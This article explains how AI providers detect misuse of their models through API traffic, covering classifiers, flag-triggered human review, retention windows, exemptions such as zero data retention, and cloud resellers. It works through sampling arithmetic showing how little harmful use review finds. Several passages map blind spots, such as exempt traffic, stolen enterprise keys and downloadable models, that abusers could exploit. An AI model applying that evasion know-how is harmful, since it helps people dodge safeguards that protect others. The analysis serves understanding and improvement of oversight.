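# How AI developers' staff review customers' use of their models, and how much that review misses

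## How a provider's staff come to read what customers do

Companies such as OpenAI, which develops the GPT models, and Anthropic, which develops Claude, sell other businesses access to those models. The buyer's software sends text to the model and receives its replies through an API (an interface that lets one program call another). Businesses use this access to build products such as shopping assistants and coding tools, or internal systems for sorting documents. The seller sets rules on what people may do with the model, and those rules cover more than the firms that sign the contract. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to businesses on its API, customers who buy access through cloud companies and resellers, and people who use any product that integrates Claude. To find breaches, the seller runs software over the traffic, and its employees read some of what the software flags.

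The industry uses its terms for the parties loosely. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) acknowledges in a footnote that the "user" of an API may be a developer or the person using that developer's application. The difference matters a good deal for oversight. Here, the *provider* is the company that develops a model and sells access to it. A *customer* is a business or developer that builds the model into its own product or work. An *end user* is a person who uses the customer's product and is often unknown to the provider. A *deployment* is one customer's product or internal system that runs on the model, and *abuse monitoring* is the provider's checking of prompts and outputs for breaches of its usage rules.

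### One request, from end user to provider

A chain of hardware shops might have a chat assistant on its website, and a visitor might ask it which cleaning products give off dangerous fumes when mixed. The chain's software puts its own instructions before the question (answer as a shop assistant, stick to products we stock) and adds the earlier part of the conversation. It sends this combined text, called the prompt, to the provider with a key that identifies the chain's account. The model generates an answer, called the output, which returns to the chain's software. The software may show the output to the visitor at once, trim it, or hold it until an employee has checked it.

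When a prompt arrives, the provider knows which account sent it, and its computers hold the customer's instructions, the conversation so far, the question and then the model's answer. The contract determines the *retention window*, the period for which the provider keeps prompts and outputs for safety checks. OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* announced a default of 30 days for API customers in March 2023, with stricter options for some. Under *zero data retention* (ZDR), the provider does not keep prompts and outputs after answering, so there is normally nothing for a person to read later.

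The provider does not know who the visitor is. A parent worried about the cleaning products under the sink could type the same sentence as somebody planning to hurt a flatmate. The provider also does not learn what anyone does with the answer.

Anthropic ran into these limits when it studied agents, meaning AI systems with tools that let them run code, call other services or send messages. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the company has no reliable way to connect separate API requests into one session. Anthropic could see Claude ordering financial trades but could not determine whether the trades went through. It suspected that many apparent thefts of data were security tests. An agent that seemed to act alone might have had a human checking its work at a later stage, which Anthropic could not see. With Claude Code, its own coding product, the company could follow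 a piece of work from start to finish. A provider therefore sees least in other companies' deployments, which are also the most varied.

### From flag to enforcement

Providers can't read everything, so they check traffic in stages, starting with the cheapest check, a *classifier*. This is an automated system that scores content for a type of harm. If the score is high enough, the system attaches a *flag*, a mark that the content may break the rules. Anthropic can run several classifiers at once during a conversation, each for a specific harm. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), these classifiers have to process trillions of tokens, the word fragments in which models handle text, without using too much computing power or causing harmless use to be punished.

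Two measures describe how well a classifier does this. *Sensitivity*, also called recall, is the share of harmful uses that it flags. *Precision* is the share of its flags that turn out to be harmful uses. Engineers can usually raise one by accepting less of the other. For example, a lower threshold flags more harmful uses but also more harmless ones, such as questions from worried parents.

OpenAI described the next stage in some detail in October 2025, when it released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of downloadable models that sort content according to a written policy. A conventional classifier learns from thousands of examples that its makers have labelled safe or unsafe, without being given the policy itself. The newer models take the policy and the content together, reason about how the policy applies, and return a judgement with the reasoning attached. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025)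 explains that OpenAI uses an internal model of this kind, Safety Reasoner, on its own traffic. In areas such as biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers with high recall pick out relevant content, which Safety Reasoner then sorts into detailed categories. In the hardware shop's case, a small classifier might well flag the question about fumes, and the slower model might then clear it under the policy as ordinary household safety.

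The small classifiers run first to save time and computing power. The accompanying technical report, OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), describes the reasoning models as too demanding in both to scale easily across all of a platform's content. Even with the classifiers in front, safety reasoning took as much as 16% of total compute in some of OpenAI's launches. Safety Reasoner sometimes runs in the background to spare the end user a wait, so part of an answer may already be on the screen when the judgement comes.

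If the small classifier misses a harmful request, the better model does not check it, and no reviewer sees it unless something else flags it. High recall at the first stage therefore matters more than the quality of the later stages.

The model that does the rereading and decides what is worth a person's time also makes a fair number of mistakes. OpenAI tested its models by giving them several policies at once and counting an answer as correct only if it matched the reference labels on every one. Safety Reasoner scored 52.2%, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model 46.3%, and the general-purpose GPT-5 reasoning model 43.2%. This is a harsh test, and the scores do not show how often the models err on a single policy. On an older set of moderation examples, Safety Reasoner scored 82.8% on F1, a measure that combines precision and sensitivity.

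Staff may then review what the systems flag, but it is unclear how many flags get that far, because OpenAI has described this step in two ways. *Our commitment to community safety* says that trained personnel assess flagged accounts or conversations in context, with limited access and under confidentiality rules. *Transparency & content moderation* says that the company's team "may review" flagged content. Given the volume, the weaker wording is probably closer to daily practice, with staff reading a selection of the flags and software settling the rest. Anthropic describes such a selection in *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, where it queues human reviews to audit its automated systems and decide edge cases.

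The reviewer's decision, or the software's, can lead to several kinds of enforcement. Anthropic can add instructions to Claude's prompt during a conversation to steer the answer, stop the answer in a narrow set of cases, warn the account holder, or close the account. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes a procedure for GPT-5 in which a classifier sorts requests into risk thresholds. If a customer's traffic repeatedly reaches the high thresholds, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, it cuts off the customer's access to the model. The description mentions no human review before the cut-off. For OpenAI's specialised cybersecurity models, however, *Cybersecurity checks* states that the company may suspend an individual end user "after human review and warnings". Whether a person reads anything before a customer loses access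 seems to depend on the model and the type of harm.

Cases also reach staff in ways other than a classifier's flag on a single exchange. OpenAI acts on reports from users and outsiders. Anthropic uses software to summarise individual interactions and then analyse the summaries together, which can expose an influence campaign whose separate messages all look harmless. According to Anthropic's *Threat intelligence*, its investigators also take leads from intelligence partners and public sources. These routes can catch what the classifiers missed, but they depend on somebody noticing a pattern or a victim complaining.

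### Three activities that share the name "review"

Providers, customers and journalists use "review" for at least three activities, which produce quite different knowledge.

In a pre-launch review, the customer describes the product and its safeguards, and the provider's staff decide whether it may go live. The staff learn what the customer says it intends to do, but see none of the traffic that will follow.

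In *flag-triggered review*, staff read content because a classifier flagged it. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* describes an example, in which internal expert review "occurs only when a classifier flags potential abuse". Reading flagged content is an efficient way to find offenders, since harmful uses are far more common there than in ordinary traffic. It also lets staff estimate the classifier's precision, but not its sensitivity, because the flagged content excludes the harmful uses that the classifier missed.

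To find harmful use that was not flagged, staff have to read a *random sample*, which is content chosen by chance, whether flagged or not. A random sample can also be used to estimate *prevalence*, the share of all uses that are harmful or break the rules. The work is tedious where harm is rare, because nearly everything in the sample is innocent and reviewers have to read a great many strangers' messages to make the estimate.

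A provider can take a random sample of customers' use without any staff reading it, as Anthropic did in its agent study. The company drew 998,481 tool calls (single actions by an agent, such as running a command) at random from its public API and had Claude score each for risk and autonomy. Privacy constraints kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand, so they checked Claude's classifications against internal data where they could. Because the study sampled individual tool calls, an agent that edited files hundreds of times in an afternoon had hundreds of times as many chances to enter the sample as one that sent a single consequential email.

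Two quantities help distinguish these activities. The *visible share* is the part of all use whose content the provider's staff could read under the rules in force. *Coverage* is the share of harmful uses that a reviewer sees and recognises. If staff could lawfully open 60 of every 100 conversations, and reviewers found 8 of every 100 harmful ones, the visible share would be 60% and coverage 8%. A provider can widen the visible share by contract without hiring more reviewers, and coverage may not change. Contracts and privacy terms fix the visible share, while coverage also depends on the classifiers, on how many flags people open, and on whether they understand what they are looking at.

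### Approval before launch, and why OpenAI gave it up

OpenAI opened its API to invited customers in June 2020. The service ran on GPT-3, then the company's most capable language model. In the questions and answers attached to the launch announcement, updated that September, OpenAI described a mandatory "production review" before any application could go live. Its staff asked whether the use was one the company supported, how open-ended and how risky the application was, how the developer would deal with misuse, and who the end users were. They gave open-endedness a lot of weight, because an application that let anyone generate large amounts of text from any prompt was easier to abuse than one that kept a human in the loop, limited the length of inputs and outputs, or stuck to a few topics.

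Developers had to fill out a long application form. *Exploring GPT-3*, a Packt handbook from the period, says the form asked for contact details, a link to the applicant's LinkedIn profile, a video demonstration, and answers about the use case and plans for growth. The book's section *Understanding use case guidelines* says that each application gets its own evaluation and that developers can learn the outcome only by going through the process.

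The method suited a small market. Nine months after the launch, OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* reported more than 300 live applications, which a modest team could examine one by one. The same announcement said the model was producing 4.5 billion words a day. Reading it all at 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, would have taken about 37,500 people, so even then staff could read almost none of it.

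OpenAI loosened the system in steps. In November 2021 it dropped the waiting list for access, but SiliconANGLE (2021) reported that it could still review applications before they launched and monitor them for misuse. In its March 2022 account of lessons learned, OpenAI said it ended the waiting list after gaining confidence in its ability to detect and respond to misuse.

That account also contains the best evidence on how well OpenAI had predicted what would go wrong. The company had built its guidelines and detection systems around the dangers it expected, such as misleading political content and malware. By the time of the account, it had stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including promoting dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. One early safeguard, a cap on output length, had little effect on violations in a pilot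 study. These findings suggest that questions asked before launch tend to cover the harms people already have in mind. They don't show that approval was useless, since nobody can count the bad applications that the form deterred.

On 25 October 2022 OpenAI stopped making developers wait for approval after submitting an application, provided they complied with its policies. A developer quoted the changelog entry on OpenAI's forum, in the thread *New Open AI App Review Process*, where participants took it to mean that they would now assess themselves and launch at their own risk. One was wary of spending months on a product and then finding they had misread the rules. In March 2023 OpenAI removed the pre-launch review altogether, which it said was "unlocked by improving our automated monitoring".

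OpenAI's announcement included no measurement of that improvement. It listed the removal of production review among several changes made after feedback from API customers, alongside simpler terms and better documentation, so convenience probably played a part. During a production review, OpenAI had asked each developer who the end users were and what the product was for. Monitoring does not replace those answers, because a classifier has to infer both from the prompt.

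Approval has since come back for a few of the riskiest models. Under its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, OpenAI reviews applications from people and organisations doing security work. Each approval covers a particular person or service, organisation, project and model, and the most sensitive tier requires a separate application. Customers are still responsible for what they connect the model to.

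### What providers ask of their customers

Now that the approval form is gone, customers know much that a provider doesn't, because they can see their users' logins and payment cards and what happens after the answer arrives. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish advice on using this knowledge. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends that customers screen content with its free moderation tool, attack their own product before others do, require end users to register, provide a complaints channel that a human monitors, and have a person check outputs before anyone relies on them, especially where the stakes are high. Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* suggests that customers store an ID with every call so that they can find an offending exchange later, warn or suspend repeat violators, and, at the most demanding level, set up their own human review system. Because this is mostly advice, a customer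 who ignores it breaks no rule until something in its traffic does, and the provider has little means of checking before then.

One request on these lists directly affects the provider's own review. OpenAI asks customers whose products serve individual people to attach a *safety identifier*, a string that stands for one end user, to each API call. The customer makes it by hashing a username or email address, which means running it through a formula that always turns the same input into the same string and is hard to reverse. For visitors who have not logged in, the customer can use a session ID instead. The identifier replaces an earlier field called "user", according to OpenAI's *How to incorporate a safety identifier*.

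With identifiers, the provider can see that forty suspicious requests from the hardware chain came from one visitor, though it still does not know the visitor's name. It can then block that visitor without affecting the chain's other customers. If a business doesn't send identifiers, OpenAI may suspend the whole organisation, which gives the provider's customers a commercial reason to supply them. Intermediary companies can also pass identifiers along. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes how a gateway, a service that forwards requests to several providers, does this.

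OpenAI recommends these identifiers but does not require them, and they do not carry over automatically from one of its APIs to another. A blocked person can open a new account with the customer and return under a new identifier, so OpenAI asks customers to prevent this. If two customers each hash their own internal account numbers, someone who spreads a project across both products will look like two unrelated people.

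Anthropic also lets customers choose whether to pass hashed IDs, and it has begun testing a fuller record. Through Anthropic's *User Profiles*, a customer can register the people or companies it serves and name the relevant one on each request. The fields in Anthropic's *Create User Profile* include country, account status, hashed name and email address, and whether the profile represents an individual end user or a company to which the customer resells access. All of these details are optional, and Anthropic does not verify them.

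## What the written rules let staff see

A provider's employees can read only the content that the company has kept and that its rules allow them to open, whatever a customer passes along about its end users. OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Anthropic publish these rules, mostly in technical guides and help articles for customers who worry about confidentiality. Microsoft and Amazon are included here mainly because they sell other companies' models, while Google sells both its own and other companies' models.

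### Ordinary business traffic

For a business customer with no special arrangement, the rules are in OpenAI's guide to its data controls, Microsoft's privacy page for the models it hosts on its Azure cloud, Google's *Additional usage policies* for the Gemini API, and Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*. Google also sells Gemini models through Google Cloud, which has separate rules in *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*. *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* covers Bedrock, a service from Amazon's cloud company, AWS, that offers models from many developers. The table's entry on who may open OpenAI's logs comes from a July 2026 copy of the company's enterprise privacy page, captured by ConductAtlas, which keeps dated copies of such documents.

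| Service | What can lead a person to read content | How long the company keeps content | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Suspected abuse; no published threshold | Up to 30 days | Authorised employees and specialised outside contractors |
| Microsoft Azure | A flag or suspicious pattern that automated review did not settle | No period stated | Authorised Microsoft employees, on secured workstations, with a manager's approval |
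| Google, Gemini API | A flag, or a project that keeps showing suspicious activity | 55 days | Authorised Google employees, through an internal review platform |
| Google Cloud, most Gemini models | Suspicious activity that needs investigation | Up to 90 days, for suspicious prompts only | Authorised Google employees |
| AWS Bedrock, OpenAI's GPT models | Suspected child-abuse images only | Up to 30 days, for flagged traffic only | Software, apart from those images |
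| AWS Bedrock, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | A flag | Up to 30 days, for all traffic | AWS reviewers |
| Anthropic API | A flag or other enforcement of the usage policy | Up to 30 days; flagged content up to 2 years | Safety staff; detailed access rules cover only consumer plans and the most capable models |

The retention periods apply to different things. On the Gemini API, Google keeps every prompt, any context sent with it and every output for 55 days. Google Cloud logs a prompt only if its classifiers have detected activity that needs investigating. Suppose the hardware chain's assistant is flagged today because a visitor asked which mixture would fill a closed room with fumes fastest. On the Gemini API, Google still has the visitor's conversations from last month, and it can review a whole project if suspicious activity continues. On Google Cloud, it has last month's prompts only if they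 looked suspicious at the time. The Google Cloud rule also mentions only prompts, so a reviewer may have the visitor's question without the model's answer.

OpenAI's 30-day limit on keeping logs also has exceptions. Its guide lists no abuse-monitoring retention for audio transcription and translation, so a business that transcribes recorded phone calls leaves no logs of that work for staff to review. OpenAI can keep other logs for more than 30 days if the law requires it or if it needs them to protect its services or other people from harm.

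Anthropic's documents conflict on whether it keeps API conversations by default. Its retention policy says that it deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days, but the December 2026 version of *API and data retention* says that it retains conversation content by default only for its most capable models. The same document calls 30-day retention "standard" where it describes the settings screen, and it offers zero data retention as a special arrangement that customers must request. That arrangement would have little purpose if Anthropic already kept nothing, so the 30-day rule is probably in force. Once a classifier flags a conversation as a breach, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. In 2030, an investigator could therefore still see that an account scored badly in 2026, but the text of the conversation would have been deleted.

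Anthropic says that employees cannot read conversations from consumer accounts by default, and that only designated members of its Trust & Safety team may read them for enforcement, when they need to. Its commercial retention policy has no equivalent passage. Similar limits may well apply to business traffic, but a customer would have to ask to find out.

### Microsoft's review, step by step

Microsoft has published the fullest account of how content gets from a classifier to a human reviewer. Classifiers first score prompts and outputs for several categories of harm and give each a severity level. Another system then assesses how often harmful content appears in the customer's use, how severe it is, whether the behaviour seems intentional, and how the pattern is changing. Repeated jailbreak attempts, in which someone tries to talk a model out of its safety training, raise the score because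 they suggest intent. Forty rewordings of a refused request would probably count for much more than a single question about fumes.

Microsoft may then sample content for closer review, but only from content that was flagged or is part of a suspicious pattern. By default, a language model reviews the sampled prompts and outputs to check whether the earlier systems were right. Microsoft does not store the prompts and outputs for this review. According to the change log on Microsoft's privacy page, the company first described this use of AI in November 2024.

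A Microsoft employee may review a complex case if the language model's confidence is too low, or if automated review is unavailable. The employee confirms or corrects the finding according to written guidelines. To open the text, the employee must use a locked-down computer called a Secure Access Workstation and get "just-in-time" approval, which a team manager gives when the need arises. Employees retrieve individual requests by request ID number. Microsoft separates the stored content by customer and keeps it in the customer's region. For deployments in the European Economic Area, the employees who read the content are also located there.

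These controls protect customers well against curious employees, but they limit what reviewers can discover. According to the privacy page, reviewers can open content only if the system has flagged it or if it belongs to a potentially abusive pattern. The pattern rule lets them see some messages that no classifier flagged, such as the harmless-looking start of a conversation that later turned abusive. But it doesn't let them open a random sample of unsuspicious traffic, which Microsoft would need to estimate how much its classifiers miss. Tests on prepared examples could give a partial answer, but they wouldn't show how much the classifiers miss in customers' actual use.

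If the language model wrongly clears a request with high confidence, Microsoft describes no step that would send the case to a person. Microsoft doesn't publish the confidence threshold, the rate at which it samples flagged content, or how many requests its employees open.

Once the review confirms enough abuse, Microsoft emails the customer. Except in severe or recurring cases, the customer usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem before losing access. The hardware chain could use this step to say that it sells pest-control products and that questions about poisons are normal for its business. A reviewer who reads single requests by ID might never learn this. Microsoft's April 2026 text describes the same sequence as its July 2025 version, so the process seems to have been stable.

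### Customers who are exempt from human review

Some businesses do not want a supplier's employees reading their prompts, and others have no right to allow it. A law firm, for instance, may be sending its clients' confidential documents. The large sellers therefore offer exemptions, which have similar names but different terms.

OpenAI offers two arrangements, Modified Abuse Monitoring and zero data retention (ZDR), that keep prompts and responses out of its abuse monitoring logs. Under either one, a reviewer couldn't read the text of a suspicious exchange in those logs. ZDR also overrides the "store" setting, which would otherwise make OpenAI save responses for the customer's later use. Some product features still save data for ZDR customers because they can't work without it. For example, OpenAI keeps uploaded files and saved conversations until someone deletes them, but it holds them to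 run the feature, not to monitor abuse.

Customers need OpenAI's approval for either exemption and must accept extra requirements. The guide refers them to the sales team about eligibility, but it does include one rule that must exempt many customers. A business that wants OpenAI to store its content in a chosen region outside the United States must first get approval for an exemption. The rule covers Europe, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, Japan, India, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. In Europe, newer arrangements with automated monitoring also qualify. A company in Tokyo that chose local storage for legal reasons would therefore also prevent OpenAI's abuse reviewers from seeing its ordinary prompts, even if it had no objection to their review.

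Microsoft calls its version *modified abuse monitoring*. According to the privacy page, "managed customers" may apply, and if Microsoft approves them, it stops storing their content for abuse monitoring and stops human review. Automated review may continue, with AI models checking prompts and outputs as they pass through. If those checks find severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft can limit the customer's access or ask them to turn human review back on. The customer can confirm the exemption in the Azure portal, where the "ContentLogging" attribute should be false.

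Microsoft tells customers exempt from human review that detection of abuse "may be less accurate" without it. Sellers rarely acknowledge this drawback, and Microsoft gives no figure for it. Microsoft also asks these customers to be ready to answer notices about suspected abuse if they want to avoid an interruption, so some of the extra mistakes will be false alarms that the customer has to clear up.

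At Google Cloud, the exemption depends on the customer's contract. Google logs prompts for abuse monitoring only if the customer accepted its standard online terms. Customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement are exempt by default. In August 2026, Google Cloud also let customers on the online terms request an exemption through a form, but the November version no longer mentions that form for Google's own models.

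Anthropic approves zero data retention (ZDR) separately for each of a company's accounts. Even under ordinary ZDR, it keeps the results of its safety classifiers and reserves the right to keep flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years. If a classifier flags a written request for help with a weapon, Anthropic may therefore keep the text for its staff to read. OpenAI's ordinary exemptions keep such text out of its abuse logs, and under Microsoft's exemptions only software reads it.

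OpenAI scans images and files when a customer submits them, even when the customer has an exemption. If a classifier detects possible child sexual abuse material, the company keeps the image for manual review. This rule covers images, so written material about the same abuse does not lead to manual review in an exempt account. On Bedrock, AWS may similarly store and review a flagged image and report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. Google Cloud's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes a filter for these images that runs separately from Anthropic's own.

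Exempt customers take on more of the policing of their end users. OpenAI holds them responsible for making sure users follow its policies and for meeting any legal duties to moderate or report content. The hardware chain would now hold the only readable record of what its visitors asked, if it had chosen to keep one. OpenAI's guide does not say whether OpenAI checks that an exempt customer has reviewers or a working complaints channel.

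The companies have begun to narrow these exemptions for their most capable models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* has required 30 days' retention since June 2026. OpenAI reserves the right to replace the ordinary exemptions for particular models and customers with arrangements it calls Private Retention and Safety Retention.

### Models sold through another company's cloud

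Many businesses buy a model from the cloud company that already hosts their data. The cloud company's staff then usually do any human review, and the model's developer may see nothing. On Azure, Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own systems and does not give OpenAI access to customers' prompts or outputs. On Bedrock, AWS gives model developers no access to the accounts in which their models run. If someone used GPT through Azure to write fraudulent invoices, a Microsoft employee might read the evidence, but an OpenAI employee would not unless Microsoft or the customer shared it.

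Customers have to check the exact product name to know which company handles their Claude data. Two businesses could use the same model through the same cloud company and have different companies' employees reading their flagged prompts. Amazon customers can buy Claude through "Claude Platform on AWS", where Anthropic handles the data, or Amazon Bedrock, where AWS does. Google also sells two versions of Claude, one managed by Anthropic and the other by Google, and the company that manages each version handles its data. In Microsoft's Foundry, the Azure service that hosts models, Anthropic handles the data for Claude.

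AWS's rules changed considerably between April and October 2026. In April, *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* described a fully automated system with no human review and no storage of inputs or outputs. AWS might share anonymised classifier statistics with a model's developer, but nothing more. In June, AWS's *Data retention* limited Claude Fable 5 to customers who allowed AWS to keep their data and share it with Anthropic. By October, the rule was that AWS would keep all Fable 5 traffic for up to 30 days and might have people review the flagged part, but would not share any of it with Anthropic. For OpenAI's GPT models, AWS now keeps flagged traffic for up to 30 days and lets software analyse it.

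Google Cloud's rules are also unsettled. Google designates some models from other developers "Advanced AI", including Claude Fable and Mythos and the GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna models. It logs all prompts and responses for these models for up to 30 days, and its employees may assess flagged prompts. These rules don't cover most use of other Claude models. The final paragraph of Google's document says that customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 must share their data with Anthropic, but Anthropic's December text says that data retained on Google's platform stays with Google. Anthropic's text is newer and agrees with the change at AWS, so Google's paragraph may be out of date. A customer with a confidentiality duty would still want written confirmation that its data stays with Google.

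The cloud company has some advantages as a reviewer because it knows who pays the bill and may host the rest of the customer's system, so it can sometimes see what the customer does with the model's answers. The model's developer knows more about how people misuse that particular model. Dividing the traffic between them makes it harder for either to notice one person using several routes. If a fraudster uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock, through Google and directly from Anthropic, each company sees only part of the activity, and that part may look harmless.

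### Classified systems and downloaded models

Governments also run models on classified networks, which the developer's ordinary staff cannot access. OpenAI published some terms of one such deployment, for the US defence department, in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The agreement allows use only through the cloud, with safety software that OpenAI runs and updates. OpenAI prohibits the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or making high-stakes automated decisions. It says its classifiers will help it "independently verify" that nobody breaks these limits.

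The statement also promises that OpenAI engineers with security clearances will work with the government, and that safety and alignment researchers, also with clearances, will be "in the loop". OpenAI does not explain how many of those researchers there are, whether they read flagged prompts, or what they may do if they object to something. Elsewhere it says they will "help improve systems over time", which sounds more like technical advice than case review. The contract clauses OpenAI quotes cover permitted uses but do not mention its staff's right to inspect those uses.

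So the agreement shows that cleared employees take part, but it is weak evidence that anyone reviews the use. A reviewer may also be unable to tell a prompt's purpose from its text, as with the question about fumes. An analyst who asks a model to summarise a stranger's travel and purchases might be doing lawful foreign-intelligence work or spying on a citizen, and the government may not tell the reviewer which. OpenAI could end the contract over a violation only if it found out about it.

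If a customer downloads a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and runs the model on its own computers, the developer receives no requests, so it has no logs to review and no account to suspend. The customer may also remove any safety software that came with the model. In its defence statement, OpenAI gave a related reason for allowing only cloud use. It did not want its models on "edge devices" (hardware in the field), where someone might use them in autonomous weapons.

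A cloud company could still monitor a downloadable model that it hosts. AWS does little of this for OpenAI's downloadable models, gpt-oss and gpt-oss-safeguard, which it leaves out of its rule on retaining flagged traffic from OpenAI models. That seems reasonable, since someone with bad intentions could avoid the logging by running the same model at home. Similarly, AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection* provides for automated checks on customers' customised versions of Amazon's Nova models, but no human review or storage of inputs or outputs.

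### How much traffic each rule covers

In a few cases, the published rules establish that a provider keeps all or none of a customer's ordinary text. Google keeps all Gemini API traffic for 55 days, and AWS keeps all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days unless the customer has an exemption. OpenAI keeps no ordinary text in its abuse logs for customers with zero data retention (ZDR). To calculate what share of a provider's total traffic is visible to staff, we would also need to know how much traffic falls under each rule.

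On these rules pages, OpenAI does not state what proportion of its API traffic comes from customers with Modified Abuse Monitoring or ZDR, and Microsoft and Google do not state how much of their traffic is exempt from human review. The pages also don't show how a model's use is divided between the developer's own API and the various clouds, or what proportion of flags a person opens.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 40 of every 100 requests to a provider's hosted models go through other companies' clouds and 60 come directly. If customers with a full exemption send 10 of the direct requests, the rules would let the provider's staff read 50 of the 100. If exempt customers send 45, staff could read only 15. The provider would publish the same rules in both cases. Use of downloaded models would lower the share further, but nobody can count those requests.

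Exempt traffic may well be large, because businesses with strict confidentiality duties include banks and hospitals, which can send a great many requests. A small number of exempt customers could therefore account for a large part of a provider's traffic. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that Anthropic's discussions about alternatives to data retention involved a quarter of the Fortune 100 and all of the most systemically important American banks. The announcement does not state how many of these companies have zero data retention (ZDR), so it shows where the demand comes from but not how much use is hidden.

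Staff could see a larger or smaller share of harmful use than of all use. Sellers approve most exempt customers individually, and a bank that monitors its own employees is a less likely source of fraud than a new anonymous account. That would make the hidden traffic safer than average. However, the same Anthropic announcement says that some misuse involved credentials stolen from enterprise customers. If the stolen key belongs to an exempt company, the exemption also covers the thief's use. People planning serious abuse can also read the retention rules, and can choose a downloadable model if it is good enough for their purpose.

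The rules are more reliable evidence of the limits on staff access than of how much staff review. Companies write these pages to reassure business customers, who could complain or sue if unauthorised employees read their prompts, so providers have good reason to respect the limits they announce. Those customers have little reason to complain if no employee looks at all. Google writes that its employees "may assess" flagged content, and it would be following that rule whether they opened every flagged item, one in a thousand, or none.

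## What sampling arithmetic says a review can find

Even with permission to open every conversation, a provider's staff could read only a small fraction of them. The number of harmful conversations they would find depends mostly on how rare these are and how staff choose what to read. Vets use the same sampling arithmetic to look for disease in cattle.

### Reading at random

Let p be the prevalence, here the share of conversations that are harmful. A conversation picked by chance is harmless with probability 1 − p, and n conversations picked independently are all harmless with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that the sample contains at least one harmful conversation is therefore:

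1 − (1 − p)^n

If a fraction p of conversations is harmful, staff who read n conversations at random have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful one when n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). Since ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, n is roughly 3/p. If 1 conversation in 100 is harmful, staff need to read about 300. If 1 in 100,000 is harmful, they need to read about 300,000. At two minutes each, that would take 10,000 hours, or more than five people reading full time for a year, and they would find three harmful conversations on average.

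Doctors use the same rule in reverse. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons that a complication they have never seen in n operations may still have a rate as high as 3/n. This is the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, and it works when n is above 30. A provider whose staff read 10,000 random conversations and found nothing harmful could say, with 95% confidence, that prevalence was below 3 in 10,000. On a service with 10 million conversations a month, there could still be up to 3,000 harmful ones each month.

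Three thousand harmful conversations a month is the pessimistic end of the range. Quigley, Revie and Dawson argue in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* that decision makers also need an estimate of the likely rate, and suggest 2/(5n) when n observations include no events. For the same provider, this gives 4 in 100,000, or 400 harmful conversations a month.

Both rules assume that readers recognise every harmful conversation they open. If they recognise only a share s, they need to read about 3/(p × s) conversations. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) does this calculation for people and AI systems that check records of AI test runs. To rule out a violation rate of 5%, a reader who catches every violation must check 59 records and find none, while one who misses half the violations must check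 119. To rule out a rate of 1 in 100,000, the second reader would need to check about 600,000.

Measuring prevalence takes far more reading than finding a single case. In Stevenson's *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* (2021), a vet who expects 15% of cattle to have been infected with brucellosis must test 545 animals to get within a fifth of the true figure. For a prevalence of 1 in 100,000 in a very large population, the same formula gives a sample size of 9.6 million.

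### Reading what a classifier flags

In a hypothetical month, 100 of a provider's 10 million conversations are harmful. The provider's classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a *false-positive rate* of 0.1%, meaning it wrongly flags 1 in every 1,000 harmless conversations. It flags 90 of the harmful conversations and about 10,000 of the harmless ones. This gives staff a queue of about 10,090 flags, with a precision of 0.9%.

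If staff read 500 of those flagged conversations at random, they will find about 4.5 harmful ones on average. A random 500 conversations from all traffic would contain 0.005 on average, so staff would have to read that many every month for nearly 17 years to expect to find one. Flagging makes their reading about 900 times as productive, but they still find less than 5% of the harmful conversations.

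The low precision surprises people because the classifier is seldom wrong. But there are so many harmless conversations that even a tiny error rate produces many false alarms. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this point about software that detects break-ins on computer networks, and concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor. The same is true of the invented month. With a sensitivity of 100%, reviewers would find 5 harmful conversations in 500 readings instead of 4.5. With a false-positive rate of 0.01%, they would find about 41.

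Staff can find more harmful conversations than they would by reading flags at random if they use the classifier's scores, or a second model, to put the worst cases first. A perfect second model would place all 90 harmful conversations in the first 500, but a real one will rank some of them too low for staff to reach.

It is also tempting to work out prevalence from the number of flags. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a standard correction for this from their work at Pinterest, the image-sharing site. It subtracts the false-positive rate from the share of items flagged, then divides by sensitivity minus the false-positive rate. For the invented month:

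(0.1009% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%) = 0.001%

That is the correct rate, 1 in 100,000. But if staff thought the false-positive rate was 0.09%, they would calculate about 1,200 harmful conversations instead of 100, and at 0.11% they would get a negative number. The correction is useful for common violations but not for rare ones, because a provider is unlikely ever to know its classifier's error rate precisely enough.

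### Coverage as a product

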